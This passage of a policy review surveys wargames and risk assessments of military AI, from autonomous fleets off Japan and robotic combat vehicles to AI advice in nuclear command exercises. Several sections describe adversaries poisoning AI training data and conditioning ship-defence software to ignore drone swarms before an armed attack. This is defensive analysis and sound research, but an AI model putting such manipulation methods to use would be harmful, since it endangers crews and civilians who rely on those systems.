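The exercise also shows little about whether the signal worked. China observed the ships and left them alone, but it may have been deterred, missed the signal, or never planned to attack that week. A defensive system on automatic is a mild threat, since it should fire only at something that appears to be attacking. The exercise does show that players used the autonomy setting to communicate, which few people would have listed as a signal beforehand.

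An autonomous system may fire at the wrong target. The Patriot air defence system was operating largely automatically when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and RAND suggests that past engagements of friendly or civilian targets may help analysts understand how more advanced systems could fail. Switching a fleet to full autonomy to show resolve increases the chance of such an accident when the adversary is most suspicious. If the fleet then shot down an airliner, its government would have trouble persuading anyone that it had announced the switch a day earlier only as a signal.

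### Why crews seemed to deter better

RAND also reported in its summary that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The moves in the game suggest this is because killing people provokes a stronger reaction. China was willing to attack a cargo ship and aircraft with nobody aboard, and the response built up slowly. When the allies killed a submarine's crew, China answered at once with its largest attack of the game. A government that expects this kind of reaction has a reason to leave crewed ships alone. If deterrence fails, though, the same reaction makes the conflict worse. Once China had deaths of its own to avenge, the presence of crews did not stop it from attacking ships.

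An experimental wargame described in War on the Rocks tested part of this reasoning directly. Its designer ran nearly identical games at the same time, in which every group lost an aircraft. The designer told the control groups that the aircraft had people aboard and the treatment groups that it was a drone. Players who had lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint. Because the groups differed only in that respect, the experiment provides better evidence about retaliation than RAND's single game.

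The experiment suggests that drones make crises safer, but RAND's game gives a reason for doubt because it continued past the first loss. The allies showed restraint after the cargo ship sank, and China went on to shoot down aircraft. If each attack on a machine seems too small to punish, an adversary may keep attacking until the victim loses patience, and the victim may then choose a target with people in it. Both results could be true, since the experiment tested the response to a single shootdown and the game followed a series of attacks. An experiment could test the effect of a series by giving some groups one loss and others five.

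RAND also reports that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not be seen as a weaker security commitment. This seems to conflict with the finding that crewed systems deter better, but both could be true if allies and adversaries react differently. Japan might feel as well protected by uncrewed American systems as by crewed ones, while China might be more willing to attack the uncrewed ones. The allies could then remain confident in an alliance that had become less of a deterrent. RAND words both findings tentatively, and one group of players is not enough to settle either.

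### The argument extended to Russia

Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, applied these concerns to the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human guidance. He argues that such weapons could turn a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, but reports no new wargame.

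Laird first argues that a government that expects to lose much of its force in a sudden attack at machine speed may strike first rather than fight back from a far weaker position. He then argues that leaders could lose control of a war that moves faster than they can exchange messages or consider a diplomatic way out. Moving faster than the enemy can decide is an advantage against a country such as Iraq or Serbia, but against a nuclear power it may also take away the time its leaders need to choose restraint.

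He worries most about radars, air defences and command networks that serve both Russia's conventional and nuclear forces. He imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030, in which Russian troops have invaded and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO intends only to help drive out the invaders, but Moscow may think NATO is preparing to attack Russia's nuclear arsenal, and may use nuclear weapons while it still can.

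Finally, Laird worries that machines will be bad at recognising restraint. If one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may treat the slowdown as a chance to advance. They may also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

These arguments depend on autonomy to different degrees. Laird says Russia already fears that American precision weapons could disable its nuclear forces, so swarms would add to an existing problem. Whether autonomous weapons would miss a pause in the fighting depends heavily on how engineers program them. A military could write limits into the software or require a person to approve each advance. The East Asian game ended with such a pause, when the US and Japanese fleets withdrew and China declared victory instead of chasing them. Missiles controlled by the software Laird describes might have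 kept attacking for as long as the ships were in range.

The fear of sudden attack has been tested most directly. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what they knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. The balance of AI capabilities seemed unlikely to affect how much risk of escalation the players perceived. This counts against the idea that a rival's AI is frightening enough on its own to make a government strike first. The finding is less relevant to Wong's game, in which the trouble came from what the systems did after the crisis had begun.

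### What RAND did next

RAND's later work took up a broader question. *Disrupting Deterrence*, by Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, examined how each of eight emerging technologies might affect the strength of US deterrence and the stability of relations between rivals. The study started from US strategy documents and did not rerun the crisis game, so it does not test Wong's result a second time.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted to RAND's graduate school in 2023, examines an earlier decision, whether to start a war at all. It uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in confrontation over a third country, in which equations replace players and each side does whatever promises it the best result. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political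 benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each adds only a marginal incentive.

The dissertation also studied public opinion in Russia, where robotic weapons made no significant difference to support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This finding casts some doubt on the common assumption that people will support a war more readily if machines are lost instead of soldiers. However, the study covered only one country and one proposed intervention, and a government that can ignore public opinion may still find robots attractive.

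Together, the dissertation and the shootdown experiment suggest that uncrewed weapons may make a government slightly more willing to start a conflict but somewhat less inclined to retaliate after an early loss. Wong's game began with a crisis already under way, so it provides no evidence about the first effect.

### Robotic vehicles in a board game

Laird mentions a strong military reason to give weapons autonomy. A remotely piloted drone needs a communications link to its operators, who may be far away. The link causes delay, and an enemy can jam it. RAND's other game of 2020 simulated this weakness in a tabletop battle.

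In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame by changing its rules and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine how well one vehicle fights another. The new rules allowed for remotely driven combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles with AI that helps track their surroundings. Blue was an American force of about company size, and Red was a Russian one.

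The participants played a baseline game, in which Blue's robotic vehicles were under remote control, and an AI game set in the 2030s, in which they were fully autonomous (Keller, 2021, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...*). Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both games. The games therefore compare remotely controlled robots with autonomous ones, and cannot show how much Blue gained by having robots at all.

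Even that comparison is rough, because players who do better in a second game may have better equipment or may have learned from the first. Players on both sides talked throughout about what the vehicles could and could not do, and changed their tactics as a result. A stricter test would have needed several groups, with half playing the AI game first.

### Jamming and the control vehicle

The remotely operated vehicles did worse than both the autonomous and the crewed ones. Tarraf and colleagues report that remote operation had distinct disadvantages that were easy to exploit. The rules made AI-enabled and remotely operated systems vulnerable to selected countermeasures, including jamming. Red could also attack the operators. Keller notes that knocking out the crewed control vehicles effectively disabled the robots. A single hit could therefore deprive Blue of both a control vehicle and the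 robots it controlled.

An autonomous vehicle has no such link to lose, but it has to find and identify its targets without help. Which type does better in a game depends on the numbers that the designers give to these weaknesses. The following figures are invented. Let j be the chance that Red jams the link in a given turn, and s the chance that the control vehicle is still intact. If the two are independent, and the operator never mistakes a target, the remotely operated robot can fight effectively with probability

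(1 − j) × s.

With j = 0.5 and s = 0.8, this comes to 0.40 for the remote robot, so an autonomous robot that identifies its targets correctly 60% of the time would be the better weapon. If jamming succeeds only 20% of the time, the remote robot's figure rises to 0.64 and it becomes the better weapon. The ranking changes only because the designers have revised their estimate of Russian jamming.

RAND's finding that remotely controlled vehicles were at a disadvantage is still believable, because remote control adds a way to fail that the other vehicles lack. But a procurement office should not use this game to estimate the size of that disadvantage. The researchers say that they tried to portray both capabilities and limitations realistically, and that future work could make the play and the AI systems more realistic. The autonomous vehicle is probably the most uncertain part. Engineers can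 measure how a radio link behaves under jamming, but in 2020 nobody could measure how well a robot of the 2030s would tell a Russian vehicle from a civilian lorry.

### Robots as bait

Players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often explicitly as bait. This made sense under the game's rules because, according to Tarraf and colleagues, relatively limited reconnaissance and indirect fire, such as artillery, allowed Red to remain static. A hidden defender has the advantage of the first shot, but if Red fires at a robot, it gives away its position and Blue loses no soldiers.

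With more drones and artillery, Blue might have found Red's vehicles from a distance and shelled them until they moved, leaving less need for bait. The tactic is therefore partly a product of the game's rules. It also depends on the commander being able to spare the robot. Keller says robots might become too valuable to throw away, and for comparison gives the price of a crewed M-1 Abrams tank as $6 million. A unit with only a few robots and no replacements might well protect them and send people ahead instead.

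Later training gives the general idea some support. Breaking Defense (2021) reported on a live exercise at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center between soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and a battalion of the 509th Infantry Regiment. The battalion had eight-wheeled robotic vehicles and often sent them on dangerous missions. An Army major called this "offloading the tactical risk for humans onto robots". The battalion made much the same choice as RAND's players, but this was one exercise, and the Army was using it partly to learn what soldiers needed from the vehicles.

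Robots could serve as bait in both the board game and the crisis off Japan. Commanders take risks with a robot that they would not take with a crew, and the enemy has less reason to hold back from shooting at it. This saves lives in a battle between two army companies already at war, but in a crisis where nobody has yet fired, a robot sent forward to test the other side's reaction may draw the first shot. The board game began with the fighting, so its players had no reason to worry about that risk.

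### A simulation with a very different result

A 2019 Army simulation shows how much results can vary with the model. Breaking Defense (2019) described nearly a dozen computer-simulated battles at Fort Benning in which a platoon of 40 soldiers on foot, supported by drones and ground robots, attacked a company of about 120 defenders. The platoon won repeatedly without losing a human soldier. According to the report, its combat power increased about tenfold. Captain Philip Belanger, who commanded the platoon, said the robots had "reduced the risk to US forces to zero, basically".

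RAND's players found weaknesses in robots that the enemy could easily exploit, while the Army's players found almost none that mattered. One exercise involved infantry and the other armoured vehicles. But a result as one-sided as the Army's would be hard to get against an enemy who could reliably cut the robots' communication links. When comparing such studies, it helps to check what the defenders could do to the robots' communications and sensors before looking at the casualty figures.

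Tarraf and colleagues make a stronger case for their method than for any prediction of who would win. They argue that such games can help the Pentagon write realistic requirements, because they bring together operators, who know what they need in a fight, and engineers, who know what they can build. During play, the participants discussed which limitations would have to be reduced before commanders would accept a system, and which capabilities commanders would have to understand to use it properly. For example, a player whose robot loses its link will want to know whether it should stop, return or carry on with its last order. An engineer can turn the answer into a specification, and it matters little for this whether jamming succeeds 20% or 50% of the time.

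Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the report, say they based the rules partly on the Army's own plans for robotic vehicles, but the Army did not envision vehicles that detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention. The robots that did better in the game were therefore ones the Army had no plans to build. This left the Army with an awkward choice. It could keep a person in control of each shot and rely on a link that the enemy would attack, or it could remove the link and accept the kind of weapon that Wong and Laird feared in a crisis.

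## Risk assessments of human-machine teams, 2018–2025

Research centres write risk assessments to help both the engineers who design a system and the commander who later receives it. Engineers face choices like the Army's, between remote control and autonomy, long before anyone can test the finished machine, so they need to know what might go wrong while they can still change the design. The commander needs to know which problems remain.

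### From 4,641 concerns to 13 dimensions

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) sets out what the Navy should consider before it lets a machine make a decision that a person used to make. CNA, the Navy's studies centre, did the research with sponsorship from the autonomy portfolio at the Office of Naval Research and a branch of the naval staff that deals with warfighting requirements. The study covers "intelligent autonomous systems", a term that includes both armed drones and software that decides whether a sailor gets a payment.

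The sponsors already had a draft list of dimensions from a group of Pentagon experts. The CNA team instead compiled its own list by reading almost 200 documents. Some came from campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, and others were national AI strategies or military targeting manuals. The team also read about self-driving cars, parole software and facial recognition. It included facial recognition because the software, like the software in a weapon, picks one object out of many for further action, and because it is already in use and causing harm.

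This reading produced 4,641 concerns, which the team called risk elements. Many were duplicates, because several analysts had worked in parallel. The team removed these and split entries that contained more than one idea. It also deleted any concern that did not arise from autonomy, that was neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. That left 565 elements, which the team sorted into 13 groups.

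Pentagon specialists then reviewed the list. Some objected to elements that contradicted their organisation's position. CNA kept them because it had no authority to settle disputes within the government and wanted the list to cover the concerns of people who disagree.

| Dimension | What it is meant to ensure |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Developers, commanders and operators mean the same things by the same words |
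| Continuity of legal accountability | A person is legally accountable for the system at every moment |
| Degree of autonomy | People can raise or lower the system's autonomy as conditions change |
| Necessity of autonomy | The military advantage justifies the added risk |
| Command and control | People keep control, and the system fails safely if they lose it |
| Presence of protected persons and objects | The system can recognise them and does not unlawfully attack them |
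| Pre-operational audit logs | Records show where the data, software and hardware came from |
| Operational audit logs | Records show what the system sensed and did in use |
| Human-machine teaming | People exercise judgement, above all over the use of force |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible |
| Autonomy training and education | Everyone involved understands the system well enough to avoid misusing it |
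| Mission duration and geographic extent | A long or wide-ranging mission does not make the original plan invalid |
| Civil and natural rights | Developers find and reduce bias, and protect people's rights |

Each element is a question, usually with a yes-or-no answer. A contracting officer can turn "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" into a requirement that the system recognise one. A commander can go through the relevant questions before a mission, as a pilot goes through a checklist before take-off. If an answer is "no", the mission can still go ahead, but the commander must reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system behind. During development, the programme manager decides whether each requirement is essential or only desirable, and the commander takes on any remaining risk.

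### The checklist applied to an armed boat

The armed boats from the blockade example, and the officer who supervises them from ashore, show how the checklist works.

The command and control part of the checklist covers what a boat can do if it loses contact with the officer. It might wait where it is, return to base, continue its last task, stop choosing new targets or destroy itself. None of these is safe in every case. For example, a boat that continues its task could sink a trawler that the officer was about to rule out as a target, and the enemy could capture a boat that waits.

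One accountability question is whether people who take over an operation learn what the system decided earlier, since they have "inherited" those decisions. Knowing this would help prevent mode confusion when one officer takes over from another. An engineer could design the screen to list every change of setting until the new officer acknowledges it.

One question about mission duration is whether the officer's choice of target expires. Suppose the officer marks a ship as hostile at noon and then loses contact with the boats. By three o'clock the ship may have surrendered. An approval that lapsed after an hour would stop the boats from acting on old information but would also give the enemy a reason to jam the link and wait.

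The checklist's questions on human-machine teaming include whether the rates of false alarms and missed threats are known and below an agreed limit, and whether relying on the software will erode the officer's skills until nobody could do the job without it. Those on degree of autonomy include whether the commander can announce the boats' setting to friendly forces, bystanders and the enemy, for instance in a notice to mariners. This matters for escalation as well as safety, because players in RAND's East Asian game used autonomy settings to show resolve.

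Some of the questions conflict. One is whether the system can detect that its operator is too stressed to decide soundly, and then make decisions that would normally need approval. Another is whether the operator can reject automated decisions at any time. If a boat had both features, its software might classify the officer as panicking just as the officer was trying to stop an attack.

Stumborg and colleagues suggest that engineers could call a system "traceable", one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, if they can answer yes to all 53 questions about pre-operational records. But yes is the wrong answer to some of them, such as whether the buyer used waivers to get around safety rules and whether the system uses open-source training data of missing or suspect origin. They call the list a first draft, and someone would have to edit it before putting it into a contract.

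A more serious gap is that escalation is not one of the 13 dimensions, because concerns that were neither legal nor ethical were deleted. The boats could satisfy the Navy's lawyers and still convince an adversary that an attack was coming.

The team chose not to rank the elements because their importance depends on the mission, and because the number of documents that mention a concern is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, only two documents discussed whether a machine could recognise surrender, although this could determine whether an attack is a crime.

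### An attempt to rank failures in missile defence

Five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, ranked failures of software that helps a crew identify threats, choose a response and assign weapons to it. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists no sponsor. Two of the students worked for the Missile Defense Agency and another was a Marine Corps officer, and they drew on this experience to write three scenarios.

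The students first divided an engagement into four steps, in which the defenders sense a threat, communicate and decide what to do, engage the threat, and check whether they destroyed it. They then listed possible failures at each step and sorted them by cause: a fault in how the systems operate, an error in the AI's programming or data, an enemy attack, or a problem between the operator and the machine.

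In the first scenario, a missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the AI recommends a different response from the one in the crew's procedures. In the second, a destroyer has met several large drone swarms that only watched it. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the software does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. In the third, bombers and the cruise missiles they have launched threaten an airfield. An AI at a higher headquarters recommends dealing with the bombers, but the local system chooses the missiles.

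The students found 29 failure modes across the three scenarios. Nineteen involved operational faults, 15 programming and eight the interaction between people and machines, with some counted under more than one cause. Only two involved an enemy attack. All 29 affected the communication step, so the students concluded that communication was imperative. However, their model includes the choice of a response in that step, so almost any bad decision would count as a communication failure.

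The drone scenario is the most useful of the three because it describes a mistake that an enemy could cause on purpose. The enemy would fly harmless drones past the ship until the software learned to ignore them, and then send armed ones. One proposed safeguard is to update the training data every month, which would help if the only problem were old data. But if the updates came from the ship's own encounters, then unless someone investigated why the drones kept coming, each harmless flight would further train the software to ignore them.

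To rank the failures, the students rated the likelihood and impact of each one on five-point scales, then combined the two ratings into a low, moderate or high risk. In the missile scenario, they judged it highly likely that the crew would fail to decide in time, with critical consequences. They considered it unlikely that the AI would fail to make a recommendation in time.

They acknowledged that the risks of a hypothetical system were "unquantifiable" and that they had relied on their own experience. Their ratings also depended heavily on assumptions. They rated the crew as likely to be slow because the scenario had already made it disagree with the AI, and the AI as unlikely to be slow because, they wrote, it would still decide in time. The ratings therefore cannot show that people are the weaker part of the team.

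The ratings in the final chapter also contradict one another. Cruz and colleagues rate the conflict between the AI's advice and the crew's procedures as medium in likelihood and minor in impact. Two pages later, they rate the crew's lack of trust as medium-low in likelihood and severe in its consequences. They call bias between the two levels of command improbable, but on the same page they rate "bias and focus drift" as fairly likely. A programme manager who used these ratings to divide a budget would divide it differently depending on which paragraph they followed.

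The students' historical evidence for over-trust is also weak. They repeat a claim that the Vincennes's Aegis system classified the airliner as an enemy fighter, but the Navy's investigation found that the crew did so.

### AI in nuclear operations

CNA returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department's arms control bureau. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) asked how the use of AI by the United States, Russia and China might affect the risk of nuclear war by about 2035. They first compiled public information on each country's use of AI. For each country, they then drew up a plausible future nuclear force, using high-end estimates of the force's size, and identified tasks that AI might perform.

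Two groups of specialists in AI and nuclear policy each spent a day at CNA discussing how these forces might interact in a loosely described conflict. The organisers asked about both dangers and benefits to avoid steering the discussion towards either, and made sure quieter participants' ideas were recorded. The CNA team combined the hypotheses from the workshops with earlier research, but the workshops did not test how often any of the events would happen.

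The team counted two kinds of outcome as nuclear risks. The first is escalation through an accident, an unauthorised launch, or a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. That leader may be acting on false information or may have correctly judged that nuclear use is the least bad option. The second is a failed nuclear attack, because the intended victim would learn that its enemy was willing to use nuclear weapons and would have a strong reason to strike before the enemy tried again.

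| Effect on nuclear risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Raises it: technical | Faulty AI systems, unexpected interactions between systems, unsuitable training data, tools that do not fit the task, enemy interference |
| Raises it: human | Too much or too little trust, unskilled use, loss of human skills, less time to decide |
| Raises it: leaders' calculations | A changed or less visible military balance |
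| Lowers it | Safer and more secure weapons, forces and communications that can survive an attack, more time to decide, help with de-escalation |
| Uncertain | Better maintenance, conventional forces, nuclear forces, planning and decision support, or air and missile defences |

Training data is a particular problem because nuclear crises are rare and each is different. Most of the available data comes from peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of software trained to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands of people, an enemy that turns from missiles to a cyberattack may be trying to reduce the violence, but the software might still recommend a nuclear strike.

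Even accurate software can mislead a leader. A president might ask whether a nuclear attack is likely, and the AI might answer yes because it puts the probability just above 50%. If the president takes "likely" to mean closer to 90%, the president will think the danger is much greater than the AI estimated. A better algorithm would not fix this, but showing the percentage might.

AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to make a decision. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and carrying out a response takes 5 to 15 minutes after the order. That leaves 15 to 25 minutes to detect the attack, describe it to the leader, consult advisers and choose a response. Faster analysis would leave more of this time for thought. But if every side uses AI to plan and attack faster, leaders may have less time than before.

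Sending launch orders automatically could have both benefits and risks. The CNA team suggests that software could send orders directly to crews, giving a leader longer to decide. Elsewhere, it imagines a system that passes launch authority to the most senior surviving commander. If that system malfunctioned while another was sending out launch orders automatically, the speed of transmission would leave little time to notice the mistake and stop an unauthorised launch.

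Several of the uncertain effects depend on how an adversary responds. A leader who expects better air and missile defences to stop most of the retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Conventional missiles guided by AI might destroy mobile nuclear launchers without a nuclear explosion, but the country that owned the launchers could still decide to use its remaining nuclear weapons before it lost them.

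CNA did not reach a conclusion about the net effect. Its team was thinking of an earlier attempt by scholars to predict war by classifying technologies as offensive or defensive. That attempt failed because so many technologies could be either. Barbed wire, for example, protects a trench but can also help an attacker hold captured ground. A single conclusion about nuclear AI would face the same difficulty, since the term covers systems as different as early-warning software and automated launch orders.

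### How many errors an operator lets through

None of the three studies estimates how often a human-machine team would fail. The basic calculation is simple. If an aid is wrong in a share e of cases and the operator catches a share c of its errors, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

e × (1 − c).

Suppose the screen in the blockade example mislabels 5% of vessels. An officer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 2% of all vessels mislabelled (0.05 × 0.4), while an officer who catches only 20% leaves 4% mislabelled (0.05 × 0.8). With the same software, 1,000 vessels would end up with 20 wrong labels under the first officer and 40 under the second.

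Better software may therefore not make the team more accurate. If engineers halved the software's error rate to 2.5%, but the officer came to trust it more and caught only 20% of its errors instead of 60%, the team would still get 2% of vessels wrong.

An officer can also overrule correct labels. Suppose the officer still catches 60% of the errors but wrongly rejects a share r of the correct labels. The team's total error rate is then 0.02 + 0.95r. Once r exceeds about 3.2%, the team makes more mistakes than the software alone. This rate counts all mistakes equally, although their consequences differ. Mistaking a ferry for a warship could kill hundreds of passengers, while mistaking a warship for a ferry could lead to the loss of a navy ship.

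The formula is correct only if c is the officer's success rate on the aid's actual errors. Testers may be tempted to use the success rate on ordinary cases instead, which is easier to measure. But the errors of people and machines are correlated, because fog, clutter and enemy deception make the same vessels hard for both to identify. The officer may also be looking at the same bad sensor data as the software. An invented example with 1,000 vessels shows the effect:

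| | Clear weather | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong labels the officer catches | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Wrong labels that get through | 1 | 19 | 20 |

As with the first officer, the software mislabels 5% of vessels, the officer catches 60% of those errors, and 2% of vessels remain mislabelled. But nearly all the remaining errors occur in fog, where the team mislabels 19% of vessels. A tester who measured the officer's 90% catch rate in clear weather and applied it to all the software's errors would predict that only 0.5% of vessels remain mislabelled, a quarter of the true figure.

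Errors can cluster in other ways. A fault in one software update would affect every boat at once, and an enemy who found a reliable disguise would use it again. Twenty wrong labels spread over a year might cause a few diplomatic protests, but the same number in one night could look like a deliberate attack on a country's shipping.

Estimating the catch rate also takes a lot of data. Suppose a test with 1,000 vessels produced 50 wrong labels and the officer caught 30. Even if the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 46% to 74%. With the software's error rate held at 5%, between 1.3% and 2.7% of labels would still be wrong after checking. Clustered errors would widen that range, because 40 mistakes made in the same fog provide less information about the catch rate than 40 made in different conditions. At sea, the navy may never learn what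 some vessels were, so it cannot count every error.

### Lists without probabilities

Critics can fairly object that a list of 565 questions doesn't help a manager who can fix only ten problems choose which ones. CNA correctly replies that their importance depends on the mission, but the manager usually has a particular mission in mind and still needs to know which failures are likely. Similarly, the mechanisms in the nuclear study can't be combined to determine whether AI makes war more or less probable. The Postgraduate School's ratings are worse in one respect, because presenting guesses in a coloured grid can make them look like measurements.

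Lists are more useful for deciding what to measure. Nobody can properly answer the checklist's question about false alarms and missed threats until someone has tested the software and agreed on an acceptable rate. The drone scenario could be used as a test with little change. Testers could show the software 50 harmless swarms followed by an armed one and record whether it raises the alarm and, if it does not, how soon the crew notices.

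Wargame designers can use the nuclear study in the same way. They could warn half the teams in a crisis game that an attack is "likely" and give the other half the software's probability as a number. If the first group chose to strike more often, the designers would have evidence for a danger that CNA could only describe.

A game such as Wong's can reveal a chain of events that nobody had foreseen, whereas a list built from documents can include only what somebody has already written down. Written assessments are better at finding mundane problems, such as a missing record of who changed the training data. A two-day game would probably never reveal that gap, but an investigator might need the record after a boat sank the wrong ship.

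## Exercises on AI advice in nuclear crises, 2022–2025

CNA's nuclear study listed both too much and too little trust in AI among the factors that could raise the risk of nuclear war, but its workshops could not show which was more likely. Other researchers have tried to find out, some by giving experienced officials a fictional nuclear crisis with AI systems to advise them, and others by running experiments in which hundreds or thousands of people chose whether to follow a machine's advice. The officials tended to discount what the AI told them, although many specialists expect leaders in a nuclear crisis to trust AI too much.

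### Advisers to a fictional government

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran a tabletop exercise called BOUNDAR(ies) with funding from the State Department's arms control bureau, which also paid for CNA's study. Sandia National Laboratories helped with the research. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe the exercise and related workshops in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. They wanted to know what might happen if governments built AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders.

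Players acted as national security advisers to a country's leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries. The project's participants came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House science office and the AI industry, including specialists in AI safety.

Each round brought AI closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Players first considered whether to integrate AI into their nuclear systems, and then what to do when an adversary matched or overtook them. In round two, the separate AI tools combined their data into a single stream. In round three, that stream fed an algorithm that advised the leadership, and an adversary then attacked the algorithm. The last round added targeting.

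Under this design, an error in an early round could affect everything that followed. Players especially feared data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the information an AI system learns from or analyses. If one algorithm draws on satellite pictures, radar and intercepted messages, its users may not be able to tell which source is false. Some players suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others asked whether engineers could do that in a crisis. An attacker might not need to corrupt much, because leaders who suspect poisoning may dismiss a true warning or delay a decision until it is too late.

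Players also worried that an adversary in a hurry would skip testing its own AI. Sharing test methods might make the adversary's early-warning system more reliable and so reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but it could also help the adversary build better weapons. Some players preferred to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. They also proposed telling the adversary that their AI was still under development.

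### CasX and DialY

The exercise included two targeting tools. CasX was an algorithm for reducing casualties, and DialY analysed the risk of escalation. Players found CasX fairly unproblematic but argued a good deal about DialY.

Wehsener and colleagues say little about why, but the differences between the two jobs probably mattered. A casualty estimate depends largely on things analysts can check separately, such as the weapon's power, the wind and the number of people living nearby. But escalation depends on what a foreign leader will decide, and past nuclear crises provide little data for training or testing DialY.

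The consequences of an error also differ. An error by CasX may mean more deaths in an attack the leader had already decided to make, whereas DialY may persuade a leader to order an attack that would not otherwise have happened if it wrongly reports a low risk of retaliation. The changes players suggested fit this explanation. Some thought DialY might suit tactical decisions in a non-nuclear conflict, or that it would be more useful if it proposed ways to reduce the risk. An adviser can judge a proposal to reopen a hotline on its merits, but has little basis for judging a program's estimate that the risk of escalation is 30%.

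The players may have worried too little about CasX. Even if its estimates were accurate, the tool could make nuclear use more likely, because a leader who believes that a nuclear strike will kill relatively few people has one less reason to hold back.

### Testing a system without using it

Some players did not feel comfortable using the AI systems but would keep them switched on during the crisis to measure their accuracy. This would produce some of the crisis data that engineers lack, but measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare the output with. If DialY predicts a 30% chance of retaliation and the leader then decides not to attack, nobody finds out whether the prediction was accurate. Even after an attack, one outcome could not show whether the true risk had been 30% or 60%.

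People may also be unable to ignore a prediction once they have seen it. An adviser who reads "30%" and means to disregard it may still argue less forcefully against an attack. A safer version of the test would store the predictions and hide them from the leader's advisers until the crisis was over.

A technical expert in the exercise made a related distinction between using an algorithm to suggest hypotheses and using it to confirm them. If the software reports that an adversary is fuelling its missiles, analysts who treat the report as a hypothesis look for other evidence, while those who already suspect fuelling and treat the report as proof stop looking. Technical players generally thought that using the algorithm to suggest hypotheses was easier to defend. The algorithm could be identical in both cases, so engineers cannot certify it as safe without knowing how an organisation will use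 it.

### More trust in people than in machines

The main finding was that players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine ones. The exercise did not establish the size of this gap, and Wehsener and colleagues recommended further research on it.

Some players said officials learn how much to doubt a report from a human source but lack a similar sense of how much to doubt an algorithm's output. They also thought a machine, unlike a human analyst, could not explain its conclusions. Several others cautioned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

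The AI researchers distrusted the systems because they questioned whether such systems could exist. The policymakers could not judge that, and tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. The two groups also used "explainability" differently. To an engineer, it can mean a technical method for showing how a model reached its output, while the policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the output to them. An official who asked for an explainable system might therefore get a technically correct explanation that was no help in a crisis.

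It is not clear that the players were wrong to be wary. They complained that they lacked full accuracy statistics and did not know how the military had tested the systems. Even good accuracy statistics can mislead when the event is rare. The following figures are invented. Suppose an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack in 1% of crises, and the software detects 95% of real preparations but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other crises. The probability that an alarm is real is then

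(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

About five out of six alarms would be false, so an adviser would be right to want more evidence. The same is true of a human spy with the same record, so the calculation is no reason to prefer the spy.

Wehsener and colleagues also say that the result would probably have been very different if all the players had been decision-makers with little technical background. The AI safety researchers who took part study how these systems fail, and their questions may have made the officials more sceptical. A real leader might not have advisers with that expertise.

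Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls the exercise useful but points out that it was not an experimental wargame, which is a controlled game that researchers repeat many times. The exercise therefore shows what these players said about machines, but not how much the source of a warning changed their decisions.

### Why specialists fear over-trust

The opposite worry was prominent at a 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI policy specialists in Washington, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, funded the workshop, and its director, Anthony Aguirre, argued in a paper for the participants that missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to check an AI's conclusions independently. He added that people in other fields rely more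 on technology when the stakes are high and time is short, as both are in a nuclear crisis.

Aguirre's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported several American missile launches. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, the kind of decision Aguirre considers rare and difficult. But Petrov is famous because he was right, and one well-known case cannot show how often officers overrule a machine. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that people sometimes distrust a machine too much and ignore useful analysis.

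In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, also fears that short deadlines, ambiguous information and extreme stress would make people over-trust machines. He thinks leaders may not know that AI helped produce the intelligence in front of them. An adviser cannot discount AI-generated analysis that is presented as a human analyst's work. In IST's exercise, by contrast, the players knew which advice came from AI.

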